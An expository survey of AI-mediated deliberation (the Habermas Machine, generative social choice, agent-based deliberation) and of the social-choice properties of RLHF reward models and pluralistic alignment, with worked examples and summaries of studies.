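The machine won narrowly, and the mediators were amateurs. The researchers put more weight on speed, since the machine needed seconds and the mediators several minutes. A separate panel of 155 people rated the machine's statements clearer and more informative. According to the paper's summary, outside judges also found them fairer, but the detailed results show no significant difference in whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

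The results date from 2023, and the machine ran on Chinchilla, a language model that is now outdated. A current model would probably write better drafts, but it might still need training on people's rankings. In the researchers' own comparison, the trained Chinchilla system did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that was given only instructions.

### How opinions moved

The main experiments involved 1,692 people in 349 groups. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so a three-to-two split scores 20 points and a four-to-one split scores 60. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. One person joining the larger side in a group of five raises the score by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to roughly one such switch in every five discussions.

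The change doesn't seem to come just from learning what others think. Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions instead of group statements, and their agreement didn't change. They also skipped the criticism round, which could explain part of the difference. But the researchers found a similar change when human mediators wrote the winning statement, again without a criticism round. This suggests that a good group statement helps people agree, whoever writes it.

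Most groups were divided at the start, and the majority gained support more often than the minority (in 29–32% of discussions, against 20–26%). To see whether the statements themselves favoured the majority, the researchers used software to place every opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then estimated how strongly the minority's opinions had influenced each statement. On average, the minority made up 29% of its group, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in those revised after the criticisms. The measure is rough, because positions on the line correlated at only 0.64 with participants' own ratings of their views. The weights are also averages, so the minority in any particular group may still have been treated unfairly.

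In April and May 2023, the researchers held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people, chosen to match the British population in characteristics such as age, ethnicity and region. Only these 200 were a representative sample, although *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes all 5,734 people in the research that way. The assembly discussed nine questions in three weekly one-hour sessions, without the expert evidence that assemblies in Ireland and Snohomish County heard.

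Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit didn't change. On five of the nine questions, there was some evidence that groups moved in the same direction, which could mean that separate groups found the same arguments convincing or that the machine steered them all. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between the direction a group's statements leaned and the direction its members' opinions moved, but their estimate was positive, so some steering remains possible. The assembly also had no comparison group that discussed the same questions without the machine.

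### From five people to a thousand

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, discuss what governments would need before they could use such a machine, but report no new experiment. They start with the reform of America's rules for allocating kidneys, a widely praised public consultation that took 20 years. A machine could read a thousand opinions in far less time. But they warn that a machine that aims only for endorsement may produce short, bland statements, and that nobody could easily check whether a statement reflected what a thousand people had written.

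They suggest splitting a thousand residents into 100 tables of ten. The machine would find a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, then one for everybody. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. But this process could lose minority views. If 30% of residents hold a minority view and are spread evenly, every table has three people who hold it and seven who don't. If all 100 statements lean towards the majority, the later rounds would have no minority statements to take into account.

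The 2026 paper also raises problems with the inputs. The reward model may misjudge people who write in non-standard English, so the authors suggest showing participants their predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes. Participants may learn to misstate their opinions to sway the result, especially when a real policy is at stake. Others may refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study in which people, particularly those sceptical of AI, were less willing to join a deliberation that used it. The study didn't test any AI-written statements, so it can't show whether experience with them would change people's minds.

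### Giving minorities a veto

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, criticise the Schulze method because it lets a bare majority override everyone else. Suppose the model drafts 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and three people in a group of five slightly prefer the insult. The insult beats every other statement three votes to two and wins. The method prevents near-copies from splitting the vote, but this also means that 99 neutral drafts count for no more than one.

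They propose that every group of participants should have a veto in proportion to its size. A group that makes up a share $s$ of the participants can block a statement when all its members prefer more than $1-s$ of the possible statements to it. At least one statement always survives these vetoes. The two people who object to the insult are 40% of the participants, so they can block anything they both rank below more than 60% of the drafts, and they rank the insult below 99% of them.

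The strength of the veto depends on what the model tends to write. If half of its drafts were insulting, the two people could no longer block them all. Chooi and colleagues have tested the idea only on preferences that ChatGPT simulated.

### Several statements instead of one

On an issue like abortion, any statement that everybody can endorse may be too vague to be useful. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, therefore use a language model to write a short list of statements, each representing an equal share of the population. For $n$ people and $k$ statements, the algorithm works like this:

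1. Find a statement and a group of $n/k$ people for which the least satisfied person in the group is as satisfied as possible.
2. Add the statement to the list, assign it to those people and set them aside.
3. Repeat with everyone who is left, until the list has $k$ statements.

This meets a standard called balanced justified representation, a relative of the one that Equal Shares meets in participatory budgeting. Let $u_i(\alpha)$ be how well statement $\alpha$ captures person $i$'s view, and let $\omega(i)$ be the statement assigned to that person. The standard rules out any group $S$ of at least $n/k$ people for whom some statement $\alpha$ and some level $\theta$ satisfy

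$$u_i(\alpha) \ge \theta > u_i(\omega(i)) \quad \text{for everyone in } S$$

If a group is large enough to deserve a statement, and a single statement would have given every member at least a certain level of satisfaction, then at least one member must end up at least that satisfied.

Suppose such a group existed. Just before the algorithm set aside the first member of the group, all the members were still available, so it could have chosen $\alpha$, which gives each of them at least $\theta$. It would have chosen a different statement only if that statement also gave everyone assigned to it at least $\theta$. The first member therefore got at least $\theta$, which contradicts the assumption.

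The proof assumes a model that can find the best possible statement and predict perfectly how people will rate it. In August 2024, Fish and colleagues tried the method with GPT-4o, whose predictions of people's ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. GPT-4o was also poor at identifying which people could agree with each other, so the researchers grouped similar participants with separate software and had GPT-4o write a statement for each group.

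Researchers asked 100 Americans for their views on abortion and turned the answers into five statements. Three were clearly for legal abortion, one was against it, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but wanted it legal in cases of special hardship. Another 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Eighty-four of them said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

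The algorithm itself may have contributed only a little to this result. When the researchers gave GPT-4o all the answers and asked for five statements, 78 people chose one of the top two ratings. A trial also cannot confirm the guarantee, which covers every statement that anyone could write. The researchers could only check each list against the other. By the formula's definition, a statement from GPT-4o's list would have served a group of at most five people better than the algorithm's list did, and a statement from the algorithm's list would have served a group of at most nine better than GPT-4o's list did. Both groups are well below the 20 people needed to violate the standard.

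A follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), allows statements of different lengths and gives each opinion a share of the text that matches its share of the population. Without proportional space, a list with one statement for a policy and one against could suggest an even split when 90% of people were in favour.

A list like this is a better guide to what a population thinks than a single compromise, but a parliament can't enact five positions on abortion. Someone still has to choose among them or negotiate. A group that has endorsed one statement at least has a text to start from.

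### AI agents that deliberate for people

Both systems still require people to write about every question. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents do this for them. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. At intervals the user sets, it checks the open discussions and joins those it judges its notes sufficient for. It then writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the proposed group statements and sometimes adds one of its own. The site picks the winning statement using the Schulze method and recalculates the result whenever somebody joins or edits something. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email points them to the contribution most likely to misrepresent them.

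By May 2026, the site had 159 agents, 140 discussions and 2,404 opinions. The opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.75, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.65 for those based on an interview about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the agents often wrote what a language model would have written anyway. Adding more agents wouldn't correct this, because the errors are all in the same direction.

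Only 8 of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion on the site had ever revised one. The rest may have been satisfied with those opinions, or they may never have looked at them.

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, including the site's own. They conclude that statements which represent everyone tend to be vague, while specific ones represent fewer people. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from two AI judges that disagreed. The researchers had these judges, rather than the users themselves, decide whether a given statement represented each agent's user better than a standard AI summary did. For the most specific statements, one judge favored the statement in 26% of clear cases and the other in 87%.

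### Is agreement the right goal?

In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026), Volpe worries that optimising for consensus may conflict with "communicative autonomy", roughly people's freedom to work out their positions by reasoning with each other. Five people can all endorse a paragraph without any of them having to answer another's argument.

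Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine's designers misread Habermas. In Habermas's theory, people who deliberate must be open to agreement but don't have to reach it, and he described consensus as unattainable. A discussion may properly end when people discover that two positions are irreconcilable, whereas the machine always returns a statement.

Palomo Hernández also objects that the designers treat efficiency, fairness and scale as neutral goals when each involves a political choice. Saving time, for instance, meant cutting out the exchange of arguments. The choice of questions was political too. The researchers wrote 175 examples, had a language model generate thousands more, and removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. One of their examples was whether horoscopes are good for people to read, and Palomo Hernández notes that they could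 have asked about regulating big technology companies. This is a fair criticism of the experiments, but less so of the machine, since a council could supply its own questions, as Palomo Hernández acknowledges. The complaint that the machine defines fairness as the highest average approval fits a 2022 predecessor better, because the 2024 version combines rankings instead of adding up satisfaction.

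In 2024, Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of the objection to consensus. They wrote that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of a "settled disagreement". In 2026 they defined common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, which could be that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. They describe the statements as proposals for people to revise or reject, not binding decisions. As for the missing exchange of arguments, they think people may be more candid in private, and participants reported almost never feeling unwanted pressure to adopt a view. They concede that participating in private may mean less trust and empathy.

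These replies show that the machine could be used to describe disagreement, and *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* makes the same point about the machine's instructions. But the researchers trained the reward model to predict which statements people would agree with, so an honest account of a conflict will win only if the model predicts that participants will prefer it to a statement that avoids the conflict. Zaghouani proposes a stricter, still untested design in which every statement must name the unresolved conflicts and link each clause to the contributions behind it.

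### Endorsing the prose or the content

People may also endorse a statement because it is well written. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' averaged 105, and length affected the ratings. Participants still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers adjusted for length, but the researchers didn't report a similar adjustment for clarity. The machine's apparent neutrality may also have helped. MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises an argument by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg that participants' trust may come from misunderstanding design choices such as the ranking method.

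The best evidence that a statement's content matters, and not just its prose, comes from an experiment with 245 people. After criticising a first statement, they compared revisions by a version of the machine that was given their criticisms with revisions by a version that wasn't. They preferred the revisions based on their criticisms, even after the researchers adjusted for length. The same model wrote both, so the quality of the prose should have been about equal. But the experiment can't explain why people preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Researchers could test whether prose quality was the reason by having the same model polish the mediators' statements before the vote.

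## The voting rule inside language model training

The designers of the Habermas Machine chose its voting rule deliberately. Companies that train chatbots on human feedback also combine many people's preferences, but usually without choosing a rule. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) note that the training method can still amount to a voting rule, most often the Borda rule, even when developers mean to stay neutral.

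### Training as an election

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps:

1. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one.
2. Developers fit a reward model, which gives every response a score, so that the scores predict the annotators' picks. They normally use the Bradley-Terry formula.
3. They train the language model to write responses that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with.

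In voting terms, the responses are candidates, each comparison is a vote, and the scores are the result. The third step turns the result into behaviour. If training works perfectly, the new probability of a response $y$ is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is its probability under the starting model, $r(y)$ is its score, and $\beta$ is higher when the penalty is weaker. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, leads to the same result in the analysis by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*.

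### Why the Borda winner gets the highest score

The proof that Halpern and colleagues give is short, and its main equation goes back to Ernst Zermelo's work on tournament results in 1929. Take a single prompt. Suppose that annotators compare every pair of responses equally often, and that the reward model can give each response any score at all. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$, counting a response as winning half the time against itself, and let $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Fitting the scores means minimising

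$$L(r) = -\sum_{y,z} P(y \succ z)\, \log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which gives, for every response $y$,

$$\sum_z P(y \succ z) = \sum_z \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)$$

The left side is proportional to $y$'s Borda score. The right side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

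Suppose 60% of annotators rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A:

| Response | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B wins. The Bradley-Terry fit gives B a score of 0.31, A 0 and C −1.24, so it predicts that 58% of annotators will pick B over A, but 60% pick A. The annotators' preferences split in the same proportions as the earlier vote on solar, wind and gas. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) also uses these proportions, with favourite colours, as an example of a counterintuitive result.

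The third step can magnify this small gap. If the starting model writes the three responses equally often, training with $\beta = 1$ makes it write B 51% of the time and A 38%, while training with $\beta = 10$ makes it write B 95% of the time. A would have won if C had not been an option, just as solar won once gas was off the list.

### Compromise or blandness

Borda scores tend to favour responses that most people find acceptable, like B, over ones that a narrow majority likes best. Companies often want this from a chatbot that serves everyone.

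But the same tendency can favour bland responses. Suppose half of users want a dark joke and half want a silly one, and each half ranks the other half's favourite last. Everyone ranks a mild pun second and a weaker pun third. The mild pun gets a Borda score of 0.67, and the dark and silly jokes get 0.5 each. If people's enjoyment is 10 for their favourite joke, 8 for the mild pun and 0 for the other half's favourite, the pun is a good compromise, with an average enjoyment of 8 compared with 5 for either joke. If their enjoyment of the pun is only 3, either joke would be better on average. The rankings are the same in both cases, so a reward model fitted to them can't distinguish a good compromise from a dull one.

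*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) points out that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences, as other voters can under the Borda rule. Paid annotators who will never use the chatbot may not bother to misreport, but an organised group that cared about the chatbot's politics might.

### What changes when majorities come first

Many developers collect several votes on each pair of responses and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that fitting a reward model to these labels gives the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many pairwise majorities they win. In the example, A wins two, B one and C none, so A comes first. This respects majorities but ignores their size, so B's unanimous win over C counts for no more than A's 60% win over B.

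Other datasets have only one vote per pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF then follows pairwise majorities. Presumably these are majorities in the data, where a single vote is always the majority. A lone annotator drawn from the example population would pick B over A 40% of the time, against the population's majority. If the reward model treats thousands of similar pairs alike, it may in effect average the single votes, which would make the result closer to Borda again.

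### Near-duplicate responses

Language models tend to write the same answer in many slightly different ways, and the number of versions in a dataset can affect which answer wins. Suppose 60% of people prefer a description of Paris about romance to one about art, 65% prefer romance to one about food, and 80% prefer art to food. Romance gets a Borda score of 0.625 and art gets 0.6. Now add a second description about food, nearly identical to the first. Art beats food by a wider margin than romance does, so its score rises more, to 0.67 compared with 0.63 for romance. Art now wins, although nobody's preferences have changed.

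Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard reward models have this weakness and propose fixing it by weighting each response by the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. In their illustration, the possible responses fill a square with sides of length 1, and the dataset contains three of its corners. The corner at (1, 1) has a weight of 0.375. Adding a near-copy at (0.9, 1) leaves the original with 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395, for a total of 0.42. The other two weights fall only slightly, from 0.375 to 0.34 and from 0.25 to 0.24. In the Paris example, the two food descriptions would share roughly the weight that one had before, and romance would win again.

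The repair depends on how developers measure closeness. They have to turn each response into a list of numbers, choose a way to measure distance between lists, and decide which lists count as possible responses. Two medical answers that differ by the word "not" could end up close together, though they aren't duplicates. The guarantee also assumes that people are almost evenly split between near-copies. Suppose C in the first example is a slightly clumsier version of B, and everyone prefers B to C. Even if B and C share half the total weight and A gets the other half, B still scores higher than A, 0.575 to 0.55.

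Procaccia and colleagues tried both methods on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini, a small and now outdated language model. The same model simulated the annotators, who came in three types that cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard training, romance had the highest average reward, but art overtook it when the dataset included near-duplicates. With the weights, the near-duplicates hardly changed the rewards. This shows that the problem can occur in neural networks as well as in the equations. But the test used one prompt and no human annotators, and the researchers don't claim to know how common such duplicates are in real datasets.

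### Overruling a unanimous preference

If everyone prefers one response to another, the Borda rule ranks it higher. A real reward model may not, because it calculates scores from features of the responses and so can't set each score independently. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the best-fitting weights can rank a response below one that every annotator likes less.

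An example adapted from Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, shows how this happens. There is one annotator, who cares twice as much about accuracy as about detail, and there are three responses:

| Response | Detail | Accuracy | Annotator's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | first |
| R | −0.1 | 0.1 | second |
| Q | 0 | 0 | third |

Suppose the reward model's weights are limited in total size, so that more weight on accuracy leaves less for detail. Two of the three comparisons involve P, which differs from the others mainly in detail. The best fit puts nearly all the weight on detail, because this gives the annotator's choices in those two comparisons a high probability. The model then ranks Q above R, although the only annotator prefers R.

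With several annotators, the budget doesn't have to be explicit. When annotators disagree about a pair, a large gap in either direction would make some of their votes very unlikely, so the fitting procedure keeps the gap small. Disagreement about some pairs therefore limits the weights available for a pair on which everyone agrees.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure can still occur with a more flexible reward model, whether the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. For scores that are weighted sums, they find a remedy. If the compared responses differ by equal amounts, and in every direction equally often, the reward model again follows unanimous preferences under suitable assumptions. Developers could try to approximate this condition by choosing or reweighting the pairs that annotators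 see. Ge and colleagues designed a different voting rule, which follows unanimous preferences and also follows the majority's ranking when one exists and the reward model can represent it. But using this rule would mean replacing the usual way of fitting a reward model.

These theorems prove that such cases exist but don't estimate how common they are. Large groups of annotators are rarely unanimous, so Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in Constitutional AI. In that setting, a response could be less helpful and more toxic than another and still get a higher reward. Both papers also treat the features as fixed, whereas many developers train them along with the weights.

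### How strongly people feel

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the reward model learns to score that information low. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of satisfaction from seeing it, and the other 20% gain 20 points. Including it would raise average satisfaction by 3.2 points, but 80% of users would vote against it.

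The researchers prove that no method can always recover how options rank by average satisfaction from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. This isn't always a disadvantage, since a rule that gave more weight to strong feelings would also give more influence to fanatics.

Comparisons contain some information about how strongly people prefer one response to another, because people choose more consistently when they care more. Suppose someone picks a response worth $u$ to them over one worth $v$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u - v))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and all values lie between 0 and 1. A higher $\eta$ means that people choose more consistently. If they pick a response worth 0 over one worth 1 only 1% of the time, $\eta$ is the natural logarithm of 99, or about 4.6.

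This information gets lost when the votes come from different people. Suppose $\eta = 4.6$, and 19% of users value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0, while the other 81% value the special response at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The first group picks the special response over an ordinary one 99% of the time and the second group does so 39% of the time, so overall it wins about half of its comparisons. Votes between two ordinary responses also split evenly, because nobody prefers either one. The special response is worth more than twice as much on average as any other, but with one comparison per person, the votes don't distinguish it from the rest.

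### How much satisfaction can be lost

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average satisfaction any model could give to the average satisfaction the trained model gives. A distortion of 2 means that people could end up with half the average satisfaction that the best model would give them.

If the penalty for leaving the starting model is negligible, the distortion of standard RLHF is between order $\eta$ and order $\eta^2$. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves

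$$\frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\eta}}{1 - e^{-\eta}}$$

which is about $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large. When each annotator gives only one comparison, no method can guarantee less than this with a large number of possible responses. The reason is the special response above, which a method can only find by guessing.

| $\eta$ | Chance of picking a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper limit for standard RLHF |
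|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 25 |

The guarantees get worse as people become more consistent. When people err often, a larger difference in value changes their choices more, so adding up votes comes close to adding up satisfaction. Someone who never errs votes the same way whether they care a little or a lot. The inconsistency that made the kidney answers hard to interpret would therefore be useful here, provided it did depend on how strongly people felt.

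The penalty can make standard RLHF much worse. Suppose nearly all comparisons involve a response that most people love but that the starting model almost never writes. The penalty stops training from making this response common, which leaves two others to choose between. Annotators have mostly compared these two with the popular response and hardly ever with each other. A tiny minority loves the first, and a large majority mildly likes the second. If annotators prefer the first to the popular response slightly more often than they prefer the second to it, the first gets the higher reward, although people value it far less on average. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion can then grow exponentially with $\eta$, and that it has no limit if developers may choose the pairs in any pattern.

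Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this depends on how closely the responses people compared match those the starting model writes. If the two match, RLHF with a cap on extreme rewards has a distortion of order $\eta$, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor. If they don't, the loss grows with the size of the mismatch, but the paper's summary describes it as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Developers can therefore avoid the worst cases by having annotators compare responses from the model they are about to train. Reusing an old dataset from a different model is riskier.

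Leaderboards that rank chatbots by fitting the same formula to users' votes share this problem. Gölz and colleagues warn that Chatbot Arena's rankings may depend on which models it pairs up, since it shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A reward model can't represent a Condorcet cycle. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. Whichever response a rule picks, a majority would prefer another.

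A maximal lottery instead picks a response at random, with probabilities set so that people would not, on average, prefer any other response or lottery to its picks. Here it picks A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. We can check this by comparing the lottery with each response in turn. A majority's margin is the share of people on its side minus the share against.

- Against A, the lottery gains when it picks C and loses when it picks B. Both margins are 20 points and both picks are equally likely, so they cancel out.
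- Against B, it gains 20 points half the time, when it picks A, and loses 40 points a quarter of the time, when it picks C.
- Against C, it loses 20 points half the time and gains 40 points a quarter of the time.

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains that there is always a lottery over the options that at least breaks even against each of them, whereas the Copeland rule can end in a tie when preferences form a cycle.

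Nash learning applies the same idea to a whole language model. Developers train a model to predict which of two responses people would prefer, without giving either a score. They then train the language model against versions of itself to find a way of responding that no other would beat more than half the time.

This explains the distortion guarantee. The chatbot must do at least as well as a draw against every rival, including the one that would give the highest average satisfaction. With values between 0 and 1, the chance that a person picks a response worth $u$ over one worth $v$ is at most

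$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta}{4}u - \left(\sigma(\eta) - \frac{1}{2}\right)v$$

Averaged over people and responses, this chance must be at least one half, so the rival's average value is at most $\frac{\eta}{4} \div \left(\sigma(\eta) - \frac{1}{2}\right)$ times the chatbot's. This factor is the earlier formula in another form, and it equals 2.34 at $\eta = 4.6$. The guarantee holds for any starting model and any penalty strength, as long as the chatbot is compared with models that stay equally close to the starting model.

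But Nash learning doesn't always produce a mixture. In the first example, A beats both B and C, so the maximal lottery picks A every time, and the 40% who rank A last get their least favourite response. Standard RLHF would have given them B. A company that wants compromises could reasonably prefer the Borda result despite its weaker guarantee. Maximal lotteries are also immune only to exact duplicates, and near-duplicates, however similar, can still change the probabilities.

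### Asking each annotator twice

A company might prefer to protect the users it serves worst rather than maximize average satisfaction, but one comparison per person doesn't provide enough information to do that. A 50–50 vote, like the earlier split between solar and wind, could come from people who don't care or from two opposing groups that care a great deal.

Having each person vote twice on the same pair can help distinguish indifference from disagreement. If everyone is indifferent, about half will contradict themselves, but if they belong to two camps with firm preferences, almost nobody will. Voting twice also helps identify the special response discussed earlier. Its supporters nearly always pick it both times, so about 31% of all users do, compared with 25% for an ordinary response. This works only if people answer afresh each time. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats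 it will seem to have a firm preference even if they don't care, which is one reason the kidney studies disguised their repeated questions.

The second question can also be about a different pair of responses, since the answers show which preferences the same people tend to hold. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the whole mix of views in a population, under certain assumptions about how preferences depend on a response's features. Asking people to pick the best of three responses can achieve something similar.

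But the extra information helps only if developers use it. Standard RLHF pools all the comparisons and ignores who made them, so a second answer from the same person counts as just another vote. Gölz and colleagues show that even with many comparisons per person, the limit of about $\eta/2$ still applies to any method that seldom picks a response that would lose a majority vote against every other response. Standard RLHF and Nash learning are both such methods. To beat the limit, a method must sometimes choose a response that most people vote against but a minority values very highly, as with the Pell Grant.

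### From the theorems to real training data

The Borda proof assumes one prompt, unlimited comparisons of every pair of responses, and scores that can take any value. In many real datasets, each prompt has only two responses, in which case the Borda rule and majority voting agree. They can give different results only because the reward model also learns from thousands of other prompts, so the result depends on which responses the model treats as similar. The distortion bounds also apply to each prompt separately, and they describe the worst possible population, which may be nothing like a chatbot's actual users.

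Siththaranjan and colleagues first checked the Borda result in a simulation. Some options were worth a great deal half the time and nothing the other half, depending on a factor hidden from the reward model. These options had the highest average value, but the reward model's fitted scores closely followed their much lower Borda scores.

They then used a real set of comparisons published by Anthropic. In half of it, annotators had been told to pick the more helpful and honest response, and in the other half the less harmful one. The training data didn't include which instruction the annotators had followed, so the two instructions acted like two groups of voters with different values. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both, and tested them on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

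| Training data | Prefers the harmful response to a jailbreak | Picks the more helpful response to harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model scored the harmful response higher in a quarter of the cases. This fits the theory, since a very helpful answer to a dangerous question can win enough votes on helpfulness to outweigh its losses on harm. But any method that averaged the two halves would probably do something similar, so the test doesn't show that the model followed the Borda rule in particular. The disagreement was also between two sets of instructions, not between people with different values.

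The researchers' own method, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each response rather than one. A wide range suggests that people disagree about the response, or judged it by different standards. In one version, the model's average scores explained 89% of the variation in value when it learned from the helpful half of the data, 77% for the harmless half and only 53% for both together. The lower figure for the combined data reflected the conflict between the two halves, which nobody had labelled. In the other version, judging each response by the bottom 1% of its predicted range cut the share of jailbreaks where the model preferred the harmful response from 32.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%.

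Judging a response by its worst scores is close to egalitarian aggregation, because strong objections from a few people can rule out a response that most people like. This is attractive when they object that the response explains how to build a weapon. On a question about abortion or religion, it would favour responses that nobody strongly dislikes, many of which would be bland.

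## Pluralistic alignment and models that represent several sets of values

Standard training gives each response a single score, so a chatbot tends to settle on one kind of answer even when people disagree. Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to design AI systems that represent several sets of values instead of one average. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims such a system could have.

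### Three aims and one wind park

Suppose residents ask a municipal chatbot whether the municipality should build a wind park.

| Aim | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| Overton | Sets out all the reasonable answers, such as building the park, building a smaller one, putting solar panels on roofs instead, or building nothing |
| Steerable | Answers from a viewpoint that the user requests, such as that of someone who puts the landscape first |
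| Distributional | Gives one answer each time, so that over many conversations each answer comes up as often as it does among residents |

The first aim takes its name from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. It suits a resident who wants advice, but somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive evidence supports it or a significant part of the population would agree with it. A generous reading of this definition could give a badly supported claim the same space as a well supported one.

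A steerable chatbot would help a resident who wants to draft an objection or understand a neighbour, though it may produce a stereotype of the neighbour. Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey but odd for giving advice, because a resident who asked twice could get opposite answers, and a harmful view that 5% of people hold would come up 5% of the time.

The aims also need different tests, which Wu and Bodhwani (2026) set out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. For the Overton aim, they measure coverage and validity. If residents support four answers and the chatbot offers five, including three of those four, its coverage is 3/4 and its validity is 3/5. Without the validity measure, a chatbot could score well by listing as many answers as possible. A steerable chatbot's answers must move closer to what people with the requested viewpoint actually think,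 since a change alone could be a move towards a caricature.

The obvious test of the distributional aim is to compare the chatbot's share for each answer with the residents' share, but the overall figures can hide large errors. Suppose half the residents live in a village where 20% support the park and half in a town where 80% do. A model that swaps the two figures correctly predicts 50% support overall but is off by 60 points in each place. Small errors can matter too. If residents split 70–20–10 between three answers and the model predicts 70–30–0, it misplaces only a tenth of its predictions but omits the third answer entirely.

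Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works available by October 2026, of which 29 specified both an aim and the people whose views counted. Only four of those 29 addressed the Overton aim, and none tested it separately for a country or a social group.

### PRISM and the people who do the rating

The choice of people can matter as much as the choice of aim. In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). The British and American samples roughly matched the census. Each person filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a chatbot, then held about six conversations. Two could be about anything, two were about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community.

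Up to four of 21 language models responded to each opening message. Participants rated every response on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they could not see. They then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest.

The models' rankings depended on who was rating them and what the conversations were about. PaLM 2 fell four places when Kirk and colleagues counted only participants in the United States. A small Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven among those in Africa. Zephyr, another small model, did well on controversial subjects and badly in conversations with no set subject, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Some of the regional differences may be due to chance, because even random samples of 100 participants often produced different winners among the top ten models.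 All 21 models have long been superseded, so the rankings are useful only as evidence of how much the raters can affect a result.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. When the group was 100 white Americans rather than a representative 100, the American sample did better on average, but its non-white members did worse, which the average alone would not show.

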